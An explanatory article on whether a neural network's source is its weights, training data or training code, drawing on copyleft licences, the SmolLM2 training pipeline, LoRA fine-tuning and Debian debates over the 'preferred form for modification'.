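# What counts as source for a neural network, and why it matters for safety

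## Source code in ordinary software, and how a neural network is made

Source code is the text that programmers write and edit when they make a program. Processors cannot run most of it directly, so a tool called a compiler translates it into object code, the long sequences of machine instructions that most users receive. Someone who has only the object code can run the program but will struggle to read or change it. Free-software and open-source projects therefore publish the source as well.

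Neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, don't fit this description well. Developers write code for them too, but a network's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A training program, not a programmer, sets these numbers, using a huge collection of examples called the training data. So when a company publishes a model and calls it open source, people disagree about whether the source is the weights, the training data, or the training code with a description of the data. The disagreement matters for AI safety because each part lets outsiders do different things. Anyone with the weights can run and adapt the model, and can also try to train away its refusals to help with dangerous requests. An auditor who suspects that somebody planted hidden behaviour in the model may want the data too.

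### Source, object code and copyleft

Suppose a shop's billing program contains the line "price = total * 1.2", where 1.2 adds a 20 per cent tax. When the tax rises to 25 per cent, a programmer changes 1.2 to 1.25 and recompiles the program. In the object code, that line becomes a few machine instructions, without the names "price" and "total" or any comment explaining the number. A determined expert could still find the number and change it there, but hardly anyone would want to work that way on a program of a million lines.

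Richard Stallman, who started the GNU Project in 1983 to build a free operating system, made this practical difference a matter of users' rights. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* sets out four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose (0), to study and change it (1), to pass on copies (2), and to pass on modified copies (3). "Free" here refers to liberty, not price. Freedoms 1 and 3 require access to the source code. The GNU Project defines the source of a developer's version as whatever form the developer changes to develop the program, and it does not count deliberately scrambled code as source.

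A programmer could grant these freedoms by giving up copyright and putting the program in the public domain. But the GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains that a company could then improve the program a little and sell the result without source, leaving its customers without the freedoms the first author meant them to have. Stallman's solution is copyleft, in which the author keeps the copyright and uses it to set a condition. Anyone may copy and change the work, but whoever passes it on must pass on the same freedoms, including access to source.

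The best-known copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License, or GPL, which dates from 1989. Under the current version, the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007), a person who distributes object code must supply the source with it, for instance on the same disc, through a written offer good for at least three years, or from a server at no further charge. The duty comes with distribution. A firm that modifies a GPL program for its own use owes nobody the source, and neither does a firm that lets customers interact with the program over a network without giving them a copy. (The GNU Project has a separate licence, the Affero GPL, for programs that run on servers.)

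The GPL defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it" and object code as "any non-source form of a work". The second definition is much broader than the everyday meaning of object code. It covers compiled programs, but also a web script from which a tool has stripped the spaces and readable names, and it leaves no third category for files that are neither source nor object code. The licence can also apply to any copyrightable work, not only programs. In *Applying Copyleft To Non-Software Information*, an essay hosted by the GNU Project, Stutz recommends the GPL for other kinds of work because the preferred-form definition holds for all of them, even though "source code" will mean different things for different kinds of information.

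A single source file is often useless alone, so the GPL requires distributors to provide the "Corresponding Source". This is all the source code a recipient needs to generate, install and run the object code and to modify the work, including the scripts that control those steps. Distributors don't have to include standard system libraries, general-purpose tools that they used unmodified (such as an ordinary compiler), or anything that users can regenerate automatically from the rest.

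Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, adopted the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG) in 1997 to decide what may enter that system. The current *Social Contract* (Debian, 2022), which contains the guidelines, states that a program "must include source code" and must allow distribution in source as well as compiled form, but it does not define source code. Bruce Perens, who drafted the guidelines, later removed the references to Debian to create the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006). Its present wording repeats the DFSG's sentence and adds a test close to the GPL's: the source must be "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". It also rules out deliberately obfuscated code and intermediate forms, such as the output of a translator.

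In practice, the two texts differ less than they appear to. In *Re: Proposal*, a May 2025 message to a Debian mailing list, Zacchiroli observed that the project already reads "source code" to mean the "preferred form", a phrase he noted comes historically from the GPL. For example, Debian insists on the readable version of a web script rather than the compressed one. Still, a project whose rules do not contain the preferred-form test has more room to reconsider what it means by source.

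These texts depend on a seldom-stated assumption that source and object code correspond. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, points out that copyleft works only if a disclosed procedure leads from source to object code, so that whatever runs on a user's machine can be derived from text the user can read. Free-software developers have spent more than a decade making this correspondence checkable through "reproducible builds", in which anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program.

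### One small model, from web pages to release

SmolLM2 is a convenient model to follow because its developers documented each step. In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) describe how a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and publishes models, made this language model. It is small, with 1.7 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a common storage format, it takes up about 3.4 gigabytes and fits on a phone. Larger models go through much the same stages.

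The work begins with text. Most of SmolLM2's came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Models trained on the raw archive perform poorly, so the team used two filtered collections. For the first, FineWeb-Edu, an existing large model graded pages for educational value. A smaller program, trained to reproduce those grades, then selected 1.3 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). The second, DCLM, held 3.8 trillion tokens and leaned towards conversational writing. To decide how to combine them, Ben Allal and colleagues trained trial models on 350 billion tokens each, and settled on 60 per cent FineWeb-Edu and 40 per cent DCLM.

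They found the existing mathematics collections too small, so they built their own. They extracted the text from 5.8 billion web addresses, scored it, and used the scores to find promising sites. From those sites they collected 7.1 billion pages holding 6.5 trillion tokens. A stricter classifier then kept only pages with step-by-step reasoning at roughly school level, and further programs removed duplicates, pages in other languages and passages that overlapped with standard tests. The larger of the two main versions had 34 billion tokens, about half a per cent of what they had collected. So "the training data" can mean the raw pages or the small part that was kept, and what was kept depended on prompts, classifiers and thresholds that people chose.

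Next, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into pieces called tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. SmolLM2's vocabulary has 49,152 entries, and its team reused a tokeniser from an earlier model. The weights work only with the tokeniser used in training, because another tokeniser would match the numbers to different pieces of text.

Now the first and largest round of training can start. The weights begin as random numbers. The model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every entry in the vocabulary as the possible next token. The training program compares this with the token that really came next and computes a penalty, the loss:

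loss = −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The program then works out, for each weight *w*, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. This slope is the gradient *g*, and in the simplest version of the method the program moves the weight a little the other way:

new *w* = *w* − *η* × *g*

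Here *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For SmolLM2 it peaked at 0.0005, and the team used a common refinement of the rule that adapts the step for each weight. The program repeated this over about 11 trillion tokens, or roughly two passes through the collected data. Any grammar or arithmetic the model learns comes from training to lower the loss, since nobody programs in either.

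The team tested the model during training and used the results to adjust the data mixture, rather than fixing the mixture in advance.

| Stage | Tokens read | Mixture | Maths score | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 6 trillion | 90% web, 10% code | 3.2 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 6 to 8 trillion | 75% web, 20% code, 5% maths | 3.7 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 8 to 10 trillion | maths raised to about 10%, better-filtered code, more DCLM | 7.3 | 16.8 |
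| 4 | 10 to 11 trillion | 58% web, 24% code, 14% maths, 4% synthetic textbooks and stories | 22.1 | 23.2 |

Ben Allal and colleagues credit the jump in scores in the last stage to the new mathematics and code data, but they also lowered the learning rate to zero over the same stretch, and the scores alone are not enough to separate the two effects. They adjusted the data mixture by judgment during training because the run used about $250,000 worth of computing, too much to repeat with other mixtures. In the third stage the loss spiked, and it spiked again after the team rewound the run and skipped the data it had been training on. They never found the cause. A faithful account of how SmolLM2 was made must therefore include decisions made during training that no one could have written into a recipe beforehand.

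Developers can rewind training because they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as it proceeds. SmolLM2's developers tested candidate mathematics and code data on a checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens into training. Later, to let the model handle longer documents, they went back to a checkpoint from near the end of training, with 75 billion tokens still to go, and continued from there on a mixture with more long texts. This produced the finished base model, which is the model before anyone adapts it to follow instructions or refuse requests.

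A base model continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. To turn it into an assistant, the team fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further, from its existing weights, on a much smaller set of examples. These included a million three-turn conversations that a far larger model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had written and smaller Llama models had screened for quality and safety. After two passes through the set, the team moved on to preference training, using pairs of answers in which one was rated better than the other and adjusting the weights to favour the better one. The learning rate in this last step was a five-hundredth of the peak rate in the first round. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests during these late stages, which take comparatively little computation.

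Hugging Face then released the model with the datasets it had prepared and its training code. But anyone who wanted to regenerate the conversations in those datasets, rather than download them, would also need the Llama models that wrote and screened them.

### What exists at the end

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) divides the parts of a model into datasets, code and weights, each with subdivisions. A somewhat more detailed list shows what each part is useful for.

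| Component | What a recipient can do with it |
|---|---|
| Training data, for the first round and for fine-tuning | Search what the model learned from, look for private, copied or planted text, train other models |
| Data-processing code | See why a page went in or stayed out, apply the same filters to new text |
| Training code | Read the procedure and run it on any data |
| Settings: network design, learning rates, data mixture and order | Follow the developers' recipe instead of guessing at it |
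| Random seeds, which fix the starting weights and the shuffling of data | Remove one cause of difference between two training runs |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Study when an ability or a habit appeared, branch off before a later stage |
| Final weights | Run the model (with inference code), test it, fine-tune it |
| Inference code and tokeniser | Turn the weights into a working program |

The last two rows belong together because weights, which *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) describes as only numbers, do nothing until inference software carries out the operations they encode. Most public releases consist of roughly these two things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends calling such releases "open-weight" because their developers withhold the training code and datasets, even when the press calls them open source.

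Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 releases against 24 disclosure requirements. Of the 27 open-weight releases, none gave access to the training code and none disclosed enough about the data for others to replicate it. All 14 releases in the more open group did both, but this contrast is partly built in because Islam and Zaman used the availability of code and data to form the groups. Their findings over time do not have this problem. Meta named the data sources for the first Llama model and the proportion it drew from each, but the reports on later Llama models have no equivalent breakdown. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists what else tends to be missing: the filtering steps, the order of training, the logs, the intermediate checkpoints and the sources that the developers considered and rejected.

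The developers of Arkios, a model for English and Nepali, published its weights and tokeniser but withheld the training code and a small private part of the Nepali text. According to *Arkios* (2026), outsiders can reproduce every number in the report from the weights. They cannot make the model again without the withheld material. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), by contrast, makes the recipes and test results public for 48 of its training runs but not the weights, so anyone who wants those models has to train them.

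A few developers publish nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI did so with Olmo 3, a family of models of up to 32 billion weights. The release, as described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), includes the final weights, the checkpoints, the exact text used at each stage, the larger pools it came from, the code for processing, training and testing, and the training logs. Releases of similar scope in 2026 include those described in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) and *Apertus 1.5* (2026). In this reference, a "fully open" model is one that comes with its weights, training data and training code.

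### Changing, reading and rebuilding

Everyone who needs the billing program's source can use the same text file. A programmer can edit it to change the tax rate, a customer can read it to check what rate the shop charges, and a buyer who distrusts the seller's copy of the program can compile a new one from it, usually within minutes and at almost no cost. With a neural network, these three people would need different things.

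Someone who wants SmolLM2 to answer in the style of a particular help desk can probably manage with the weights, the inference code, some training software and a few thousand sample answers. They don't need any of the 11 trillion tokens used to train the base model. Hugging Face's own team worked the same way when it turned the base model into an assistant. But Basdevant and colleagues note that there seems to be no trivial way to remove what the model learned from a set of fraudulent documents without retraining the whole system, which requires the data, the code and the money.

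It is harder to say what someone should read to understand a neural network. Someone who opens the weights finds 1.7 billion numbers and no line that contains the tax rate. The training code is legible and can be short. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, describes a complete small chatbot project, from training to web page, in around 8,000 lines. Yet a person could study all of them and still not know how the finished model will answer a given question, because the same code run on different text produces a different model. The training data supplies some of the missing information. Ettinger and colleagues say that researchers can trace Olmo 3's written reasoning back to the text it trained on. But researchers cannot tell from the data alone which of its patterns the model absorbed.

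Someone who wants to rebuild the model needs the most. Hatta lists the training code, the dataset, the settings, the random numbers drawn during training, the software tools and the hardware among the things that jointly determine the result, and no one of them is enough to reconstruct it. Even with all the published parts, a second run may produce somewhat different weights. Training a very small model can be cheap. The price starts at about $100 for nanochat, and *ufakzeka-1* (2026) puts the budget for a Turkish model of 151 million weights at a few hundred dollars. SmolLM2 cost a quarter of a million dollars. Ettinger and colleagues put training the larger Olmo 3 model at $2.75 million and about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors.

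Basdevant and colleagues ask whether the dataset should count as the source code of the weights, or whether the model itself is the preferred thing to modify, but they leave the question open. In the Debian discussion, Zacchiroli suggested that trained models might be the first kind of work with several "source codes" at once, one that people prefer for fine-tuning and another for retraining.

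## What the preferred-form test asks

The GPL defines source as the preferred form for making modifications. This leaves open whose preference counts, which modifications matter, and whether the cost of working from a form may affect the preference. Programmers seldom notice these gaps because, for software like the billing program, everyone would choose the same text file regardless of cost.

In June 2003 Sam Hartman, a Debian developer, asked on a project mailing list whether anyone had ever seen a real case in which the preferred form was unclear. Richard Braakman knew of two. Many people distribute images as PNG or JPEG files, although the artist probably worked in a richer format. Somebody had also put a ROM image (the contents of a memory chip) into the public domain when its source no longer existed. The thread, *Defining 'preferred form for making modifications'*, ran for more than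 a week, and people arguing about neural networks have since discussed many of the same questions.

### Whose preference

Francesco Poli's essay *What is source code?* defines source as the form that whoever last modified the work prefers for making changes. Someone who has made a real change has shown which form they prefer, and Poli thinks this is much better evidence than a claim about changes nobody has made yet. On this view, a program's source can change form. If a programmer translates a Pascal program into C++ and edits the C++ from then on, the C++ becomes the source.

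Poli's rule deals easily with minified JavaScript, web scripts stripped of their comments and readable names. In a 2014 Debian discussion, one participant argued that a minified script was still source code because browsers run it directly. He had restored the layout of one such file with another tool and found it more readable than some of the Python he saw every day. Another developer replied that he could fix a bug in a minified script, but would find it very hard to get right, especially without the original names. Under Poli's rule, the readable version is the source because the script's author edits that version, however hard the minified one is to fix. Debian's *source-is-missing*, a template for reporting packages with files that seem to lack their preferred form, still sets the severity to "serious".

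Going by what the last developer did is unreliable because developers can do odd things, sometimes on purpose. Thomas Bushnell pointed out in the 2003 thread that anyone can change a line of text inside a compiled program without touching its code. If that edit made the compiled file the preferred form, a company could escape the GPL by altering a few characters. Anthony DeRobertis answered that a court would ask what a reasonable person would prefer, and would not accept the trick. His answer is sensible, but it replaces the actual developer with an imagined one, and people can easily disagree about what that person would do with 11 trillion tokens of text.

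Others would let the recipients decide. In February 2025 Sam Johnston argued on a Debian list that software vendors do not get to tell users what counts as an improvement. He wrote that some users would certainly use the training data, so developers must include it. Johnston's reading lets the most demanding recipient decide, even if few people share that recipient's needs. Hartman replied that Debian instead looks at what the people working on the package and upstream (the original developers) do when they modify the software, and generally accepts that.

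Even if only developers count, the weights don't automatically win. A post in *What does "preferred form" really mean in Open Source?*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, pointed out that people who build models keep filtering and deduplicating their data and comparing the models that result. They evidently prefer to modify the data too. SmolLM2's developers did this when they trained trial models on different mixtures of text, but they later made the assistant by starting from the base model's weights. Judged by their own practice, the source of the base model includes the data, while the source of the assistant is the base weights and the examples used for fine-tuning. (A straw poll in the same thread had 87 per cent choosing data over weights, but only 15 people voted.)

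People who enforce the GPL apply a more modest standard. Bradley Kuhn, who has spent years pursuing violations, wrote in *Thoughts On GPL Compliance of Red Hat's Linux Distribution* (2011) that the distributor must provide complete sources that a sufficiently skilled developer can use without reverse engineering. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, had started to publish the source of its kernel, the core of the system, as one large archive instead of supplying the original code and its own changes separately. *Red Hat's "Obfuscated" Kernel Source* called this discouraging, because outsiders could no longer easily see what Red Hat had changed. Kuhn saw no evidence of a violation. He wrote that making collaboration difficult may go against the spirit of the licence, but that a recipient who can unpack the files, compile them and run an equivalent program has what the licence requires.

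Kuhn's standard is awkward to apply to a model. People can fine-tune weights without reverse engineering them. But Kuhn also had in mind a recipient who rebuilds the program, and a recipient with only the weights lacks the materials to rebuild them.

### Which changes, and at what price

The test has to compare forms, and the result can depend on the change someone wants to make. Poli rejects the simpler rule that any form people can reasonably modify is source, because that rule excludes nothing. A patient person can make any change to a compiled program with a hex editor, a tool for changing the raw bytes of a file.

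Artists, for example, often work on a picture in layers, with the background in one and the lettering in another, and then merge them into a flat file for publication. Someone who wants to move the lettering needs the layers. Henning Makholm observed in 2003 that other people prefer to edit the pixels of the flat file because they don't want to learn a layered editor. Bushnell still considered the layered file the preferred form, since anyone who has it can easily convert it to the flat one. Nobody can reliably recover the layers from the flat file. He was also willing to call both files source in some cases.

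Training data and code are related to weights in a similar way, but converting them into weights is far from simple. A person who received SmolLM2's data and code without its weights would have to pay for the whole training run before they had a model to fine-tune. Bushnell's argument is therefore a reason to want the data and code, which allow more kinds of change, but no reason to think that recipients could do without the weights.

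Zacchiroli made a similar distinction in May 2025, in reply to Aigars Mahinovs, who found it hard to believe that anyone would rather search through gigabytes of text and edit it by hand than adjust the script that prepares it. Zacchiroli agreed that most modifications of large models, counted by uses or by users, will start from the weights. But he thought it beyond dispute that the most general way of modifying a model requires the full training dataset and pipeline. Most people cannot afford to retrain a large model, and neither can Debian. Zacchiroli thought that having the data still made a difference, and that Debian had to decide how much to require.

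Hartman gives more weight to the cost of training. In *Proposal Alternative* (2025), a text he offered for a vote in Debian, he argued that this cost often makes the model itself the preferred form. He also rejected the idea that people who had the original data would choose to start from it. Russ Allbery, another Debian developer, had come to a similar view of actual practice from maintaining the package for gnubg, a backgammon program that uses a neural network. Allbery wrote that he had frequently patched its ordinary code but had never considered changing the training data and "recompiling".

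If the preferred form depends on what training costs, it will vary from model to model. Many people could afford to retrain nanochat, but very few could afford to retrain the larger Olmo 3 model. Hartman accepts this, and calls the original data "a great option" where full retraining is practical. But then some models' weights would count as source while others' would not, and which ones did would change whenever computing became cheaper. Judging preference as if training were free gives a more consistent answer. People would nearly always prefer the data and code, because they could use them to make the weights whenever they wanted. The weakness of this reading is that hardly anyone can train for free.

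Poli considers a milder version of the problem with audio and video. An editor may work on a huge uncompressed file, save a compressed copy and delete the original to free up storage. In Poli's view, the compressed copy is now the source, and it may be the source even if the original survives, as long as the original is too unwieldy to edit. But a developer who keeps the huge file for future changes, and refuses to share it because the network connection is too slow, is not distributing free software. A file's size can therefore affect which form people prefer to edit, but it doesn't excuse withholding the form they do prefer. By the same reasoning, a model's weights could count as source if its developers themselves work from the weights. Developers who go back to the data for each new version could not use the dataset's size as a reason not to publish it.

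Poli's argument about photographs applies only imperfectly to training data. He argues that the people and objects in front of the camera are not the preferred form for modifying a digital photograph, since they serve only to create it again from scratch. One could say the same of the web pages behind a language model, which would help the case against data. But training data, unlike a landscape, consists of files that can be copied and sent with the model, and SmolLM2's developers spent much of their effort editing those files.

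### The parity rule and the deleted original

Under the final condition in Hartman's proposal, a form cannot be the preferred one if the upstream developers have "a more preferred form of modification that is not public". This condition avoids much of this guesswork because it compares what the public has with what the developers have, so nobody has to say which form would be best in the abstract. The FAQ to the Open Source Initiative's *THE open source ai definition 1.0* explains the preferred-form requirement similarly, saying that everyone should have the same ability as the original developers to fork the work, that is, to copy it and develop the copy separately.

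A minified script fails the parity test if its author keeps the readable version private. So does a PDF exported from a drawing program if the artist keeps the original drawing and would go back to it to make changes. A model whose developers keep the training data private passes if they would rather make changes from the weights, and fails if they would rather work from the data.

Outsiders often cannot check any of this. Zacchiroli mentioned PDFs and images that people can edit in free programs, although their makers probably used Adobe Illustrator or Photoshop. He was not sure that Debian consistently demanded the originals.

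The test is harder to apply when the original has been deleted. In 2011 a Debian package contained a scientific paper only as PostScript, a format meant for printing, and discussion of the package turned to what counts as source in that case. Poli distinguished secret source from lost source. If the developer keeps a better form private, the work is not free, but if nobody has that form any longer, nobody can prefer it, and the best surviving form is the source. Don Armstrong explained that once the original has disappeared, the developer is no longer in a privileged position, and copyleft is meant to put users on the same footing as the creator.

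Weyer objected in *Lost sources* (2011) that outsiders can't tell a lost source file from a secret one. He described a developer who modifies a GPL program, compiles it, deliberately deletes the modified source code and distributes only the compiled file. Under Poli's rule, that file would then be its own source. Armstrong replied that no sane developer would do this, and that Debian should hesitate to distribute such a program anyway. Weyer also thought it wasn't enough to give recipients only what the last developer still has. That developer received the original program with its source, so the next recipient should get the modified program with its source too.

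Bushnell had taken an even stricter view in 2003. He wrote that if someone destroys the source, the object code "does not somehow mutate into source". His example was a programmer who writes a program in an editor, never saves the text, and keeps only the compiled result. The programmer preferred to work on the text, so in Bushnell's view nobody could distribute the compiled program with complete source as the GPL requires. DeRobertis gave the good counterexample of an artist who merges the layers of an image and then retouches it pixel by pixel. No other file contains the finished picture, so DeRobertis argued that the flat file must be the preferred form. Bushnell replied that the original remains part of the source even when nobody can convert it automatically into the published version. He was reading version 2 of the GPL. Version 3, which came later, refers explicitly to the source needed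 to generate the object code.

Armstrong's reassurance is weaker for neural networks. A programmer who deletes an ordinary program's source code makes the program very hard to maintain. Allbery suspected that some model developers would start over if they wanted to retrain, and would treat at least part of the old data as disposable. Matthew Vernon then asked what the preferred form of gnubg's training data could be if its developers would start from scratch. Developers like these lose little by deleting the data, and under the parity rule, deleting it removes any doubt about whether their weights qualify as source.

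The rule can also penalise developers who behave well. Suppose a team trains a spam filter on private email, keeps the messages to improve the filter, and publishes a careful description of them because it cannot publish the messages. This team fails the parity test, while a team that erased its data and described nothing would pass. Hartman recognised that his text dealt poorly with developers who cannot share their data. He suggested dropping the condition and trusting the team that reviews new Debian packages to notice bad faith. He also did not want to penalise poor record-keeping, since Debian had never required free software to be of high quality.

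Weyer's second objection applies most directly to models built on other models. Suppose a company fine-tunes Olmo 3, deletes its fine-tuning examples and publishes the new weights. Users can do as much with the new model as the company can. But the company received Olmo 3 with its training data, and it has passed on the new model without the fine-tuning examples, which are part of that model's training data.

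### Source as something to read

Allbery had been undecided in April 2025. He found it "pleasingly ideologically coherent" to treat weights as compiled output and training data as their source, but he doubted that Debian could follow such a policy in practice. By May he had settled on a wider definition, under which source must pass the preferred-form test and people must also be able, with or without tools, to audit it and learn from it how the developers built the software. He accepted that weights are enough for some modifications but doubted that they are enough for all. His deeper objection was that he could not analyse weights to find out what choices the developers had made, such as how to label the examples. He thought the enormous size of training data was the best argument against requiring it, but not a good enough one.

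Allbery held to this even for developers who never kept their data, so in his view a developer gains nothing by deleting it. He thinks source should mean more than being, in theory, in the same position as upstream.

The GPL's definition does not contain Allbery's extra conditions. A badly written program without comments still has source code, and Kuhn would not call it a violation. But the GNU Project's freedom 1 covers studying a program as well as changing it. For an ordinary program, one text file serves both purposes, so the definition loses nothing by mentioning only modification. Allbery's notion still covers both purposes when they require different files.

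The test also excludes much useful software. Allbery gives the example of an image classifier that recognises cats. He thinks training it on other people's photographs is probably fair use, which copyright law allows without permission. But nobody can redistribute the labelled pictures as free software unless the photographers consent, so in his view the classifier has no source and cannot be free. Hartman had the same difficulty with spam filters, and it troubled him more because earlier refusals had concerned particular programs whose owners could have granted the missing rights. No spam filter could qualify, however committed its developers were to free software, unless they trained it only on freely licensed messages, which would make it much worse.

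Some of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers could count how often people modify models from weights and how often from data, ask developers whether they keep and reuse their datasets, and find out which changes fail without retraining. Mahinovs and Johnston disagree partly about such facts, but Allbery and Hartman disagree about them much less. Both accept that people often work from weights, that retraining can be very expensive, and that some datasets will never be free to share. Hartman wants source to give users a practical way to change their software, and Allbery also wants it to show them how the software was made, so better figures on fine-tuning would probably not resolve their disagreement. Hartman made a similar point on the Open Source Initiative's forum in 2024. According to the Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* update for that week, he thought that agreement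 on the preferred form depends on the user's objectives.

Zacchiroli's suggestion that a model may have several sources fits this well. He does not assume that "source code" and "preferred form" are the same thing, so Debian could keep the preferred-form test for ordinary programs and decide separately what it wants from a model. Accepting several sources does not settle how many a developer must supply, however. Poli says that either of two equally preferred forms can count as the source, which suggests that one is enough, but he was thinking of forms that serve the same purpose equally well. Someone who needs to retrain a model gains little from the form that suits fine-tuning. Soren Stoutner, another Debian developer, called training data only "one of the preferred forms" and still wanted Debian to require it for anything in its main archive.

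## The case for weights as source

The usual argument for counting weights as source starts from what people do when they change a model:

1. The source of a work is the form people start from when they change it.
2. People who change neural networks, including the developers, mostly start from the weights.
3. So the weights are the source.

The first premise is a rough version of the preferred-form test, with Poli's emphasis on changes people have actually made. The second is a factual claim. Sam Hartman relied on both in *A Different Take on AI* (2025), where he told Debian he would argue for accepting models without their original data. He came to this view while trying to reduce bias in models as a side project.

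### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning adjusts all the released weights by the same rule as the original training, usually in smaller steps. It needs a lot of memory because the program has to store a gradient and, with the usual method, two running averages for each weight. The result is a new set of weights as large as the old one.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs much less memory. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) calls it the dominant technique for fine-tuning large models. Most of a language model's weights sit in big rectangular tables called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix *W* alone and learns a correction to add to it:

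new *W* = *W* + *B* × *A*

Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so it holds 16,777,216 weights. In the simplest correction, *B* is a single column and *A* a single row, each with 4,096 numbers. The change to the weight in the third row and fifth column is the third number in *B* times the fifth number in *A*, and every other change is calculated the same way. So 8,192 numbers determine 16.8 million changes, although the changes can't all be chosen independently. A rank-16 correction adds up sixteen such pairs of columns and rows. It has 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 numbers to train, 0.8 per cent as many as *W* has. At two bytes per number, *W* takes up about 34 megabytes and the correction about a quarter of a megabyte.

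Users can keep these corrections in a separate file, called an adapter, and load it alongside the base model, or they can add them to the weights permanently. LoRA saves memory and storage, but *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) points out that it adds some computation while the adapter stays separate.

LoRA often gives slightly worse results than full fine-tuning. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the two methods on Qwen and Llama models in 72 matched pairs of runs. Full fine-tuning did at least as well in every pair, but in the median pair LoRA achieved 98 per cent of full fine-tuning's improvement, while training between 3.1 and 12.6 per cent as many weights. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews some earlier studies that found clearer gaps. On a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning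 at teaching the model to follow instructions and at continuing its first round of training on new text. Rank 256 closed the gap for instructions only. A developer who wants a model to absorb a large body of new material may therefore have to adjust all the weights, but can still start from the released ones.

SmolLM2 illustrates how much less it costs to fine-tune a model than to train one from scratch. Its main training run cost about $250,000 for 11 trillion tokens, or 2.3 cents per million tokens. For a given model, the computing needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. Suppose a firm fine-tunes all of SmolLM2's weights in three passes through 5,000 help-desk answers of 500 tokens each. That is 7.5 million tokens, which would cost about 17 cents at the same rate. Hugging Face's own fine-tuning made two passes through a million conversations, and the computing would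 have cost about $45 if these averaged 1,000 tokens.

Real bills are higher because small jobs use the hardware less efficiently, people run several trials before they get a good result, and somebody has to write or generate the examples. But even if the help-desk job cost $250, that would be a thousandth of the price of training the base model again.

### What people start from

Hugging Face lets people who upload a model record which model they made it from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these records in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* to draw family trees among the 1.86 million models then on the site. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 contained 147 models in five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, five as fine-tuned versions and 13 as quantised copies, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Some families went nearly 40 generations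 deep, so their later developers started from weights that dozens of others had already changed. These developers often had little information beyond the weights. Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's.

The most popular starting point is now Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, put the number of Qwen derivatives at 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were over 300,000. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted more strictly. They included only derivatives of about 1,500 leading language models, and excluded any with five downloads or fewer and copies merely converted to run on people's own computers. By this count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from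 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Alibaba publishes Qwen's weights but not its training data, so people made these derivatives without that data.

Large companies also start from existing weights. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese article on the Hugging Face report, most American open models with over 100 billion weights from the first seven months of 2026 began as Chinese models, which American developers fine-tuned, quantised, converted or adapted to particular hardware.

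These figures need some care, because quantising or converting a model changes how it is stored much more than how it behaves, and few people would call that modifying it in the sense that matters here. Many derivatives also have almost no users. The same article reports that 85.6 per cent of all models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) weights models by downloads and finds that those using LoRA or similar methods rose from 0.7 per cent of downloads up to 2022 to only 8.8 per cent in 2025. But the records miss a great deal. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that fewer than 30 per cent of models on the site name a parent, and models that companies fine-tune for their own use may never appear there.

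The bigger problem is that most of these people had no choice but to start from weights. Nobody outside Alibaba can start from Qwen's training data, so the counts show that people can do a lot with weights, but not that they would still choose weights if they also had the data. The choice is also becoming rarer. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data fell from 79 per cent of downloads in 2022 to about 40 per cent in 2025.

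Stronger evidence comes from developers who have everything used to train a model and still start from its weights. Hugging Face made the SmolLM2 assistant this way, and the Allen Institute built the Olmo 3 models for step-by-step reasoning and for ordinary chat on a shared base. Such cases have changed some minds. Christian Kastner, a Debian developer, wrote in February 2025 that until recently he would have insisted on being able to run a modified training process, which requires the data. He reconsidered because developers were building useful new models from existing ones, as DeepSeek had done with Meta's Llama.

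People can also make some changes only from weights. According to the atlas, language-model developers have widely taken up merging, which combines the weights of two or more models into one, and merged models often become more popular than their parents. Someone with only the parents' training data would have to train those models before merging them.

### The next version

So the second premise is true of most changes, and probably of nearly all changes by outsiders. But developers who want a better base model also work on its data, as SmolLM2's team did.

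Hartman partly avoids this objection by considering developers whose software includes a model, such as an assistant inside a word processor. They keep a set of fine-tuning examples, try it on Llama, Mistral's models and newer models, and switch whenever a different base model performs better. They never touch a base model's training data, but they do edit their own examples, and Hartman says Debian would probably need those in full. On his view, then, the source of the assistant is the base model's weights together with the fine-tuning data. A company that publishes a chatbot's final weights but withholds the examples it still works from does not meet his standard, though it would meet the simpler one, that weights are source because people start from them.

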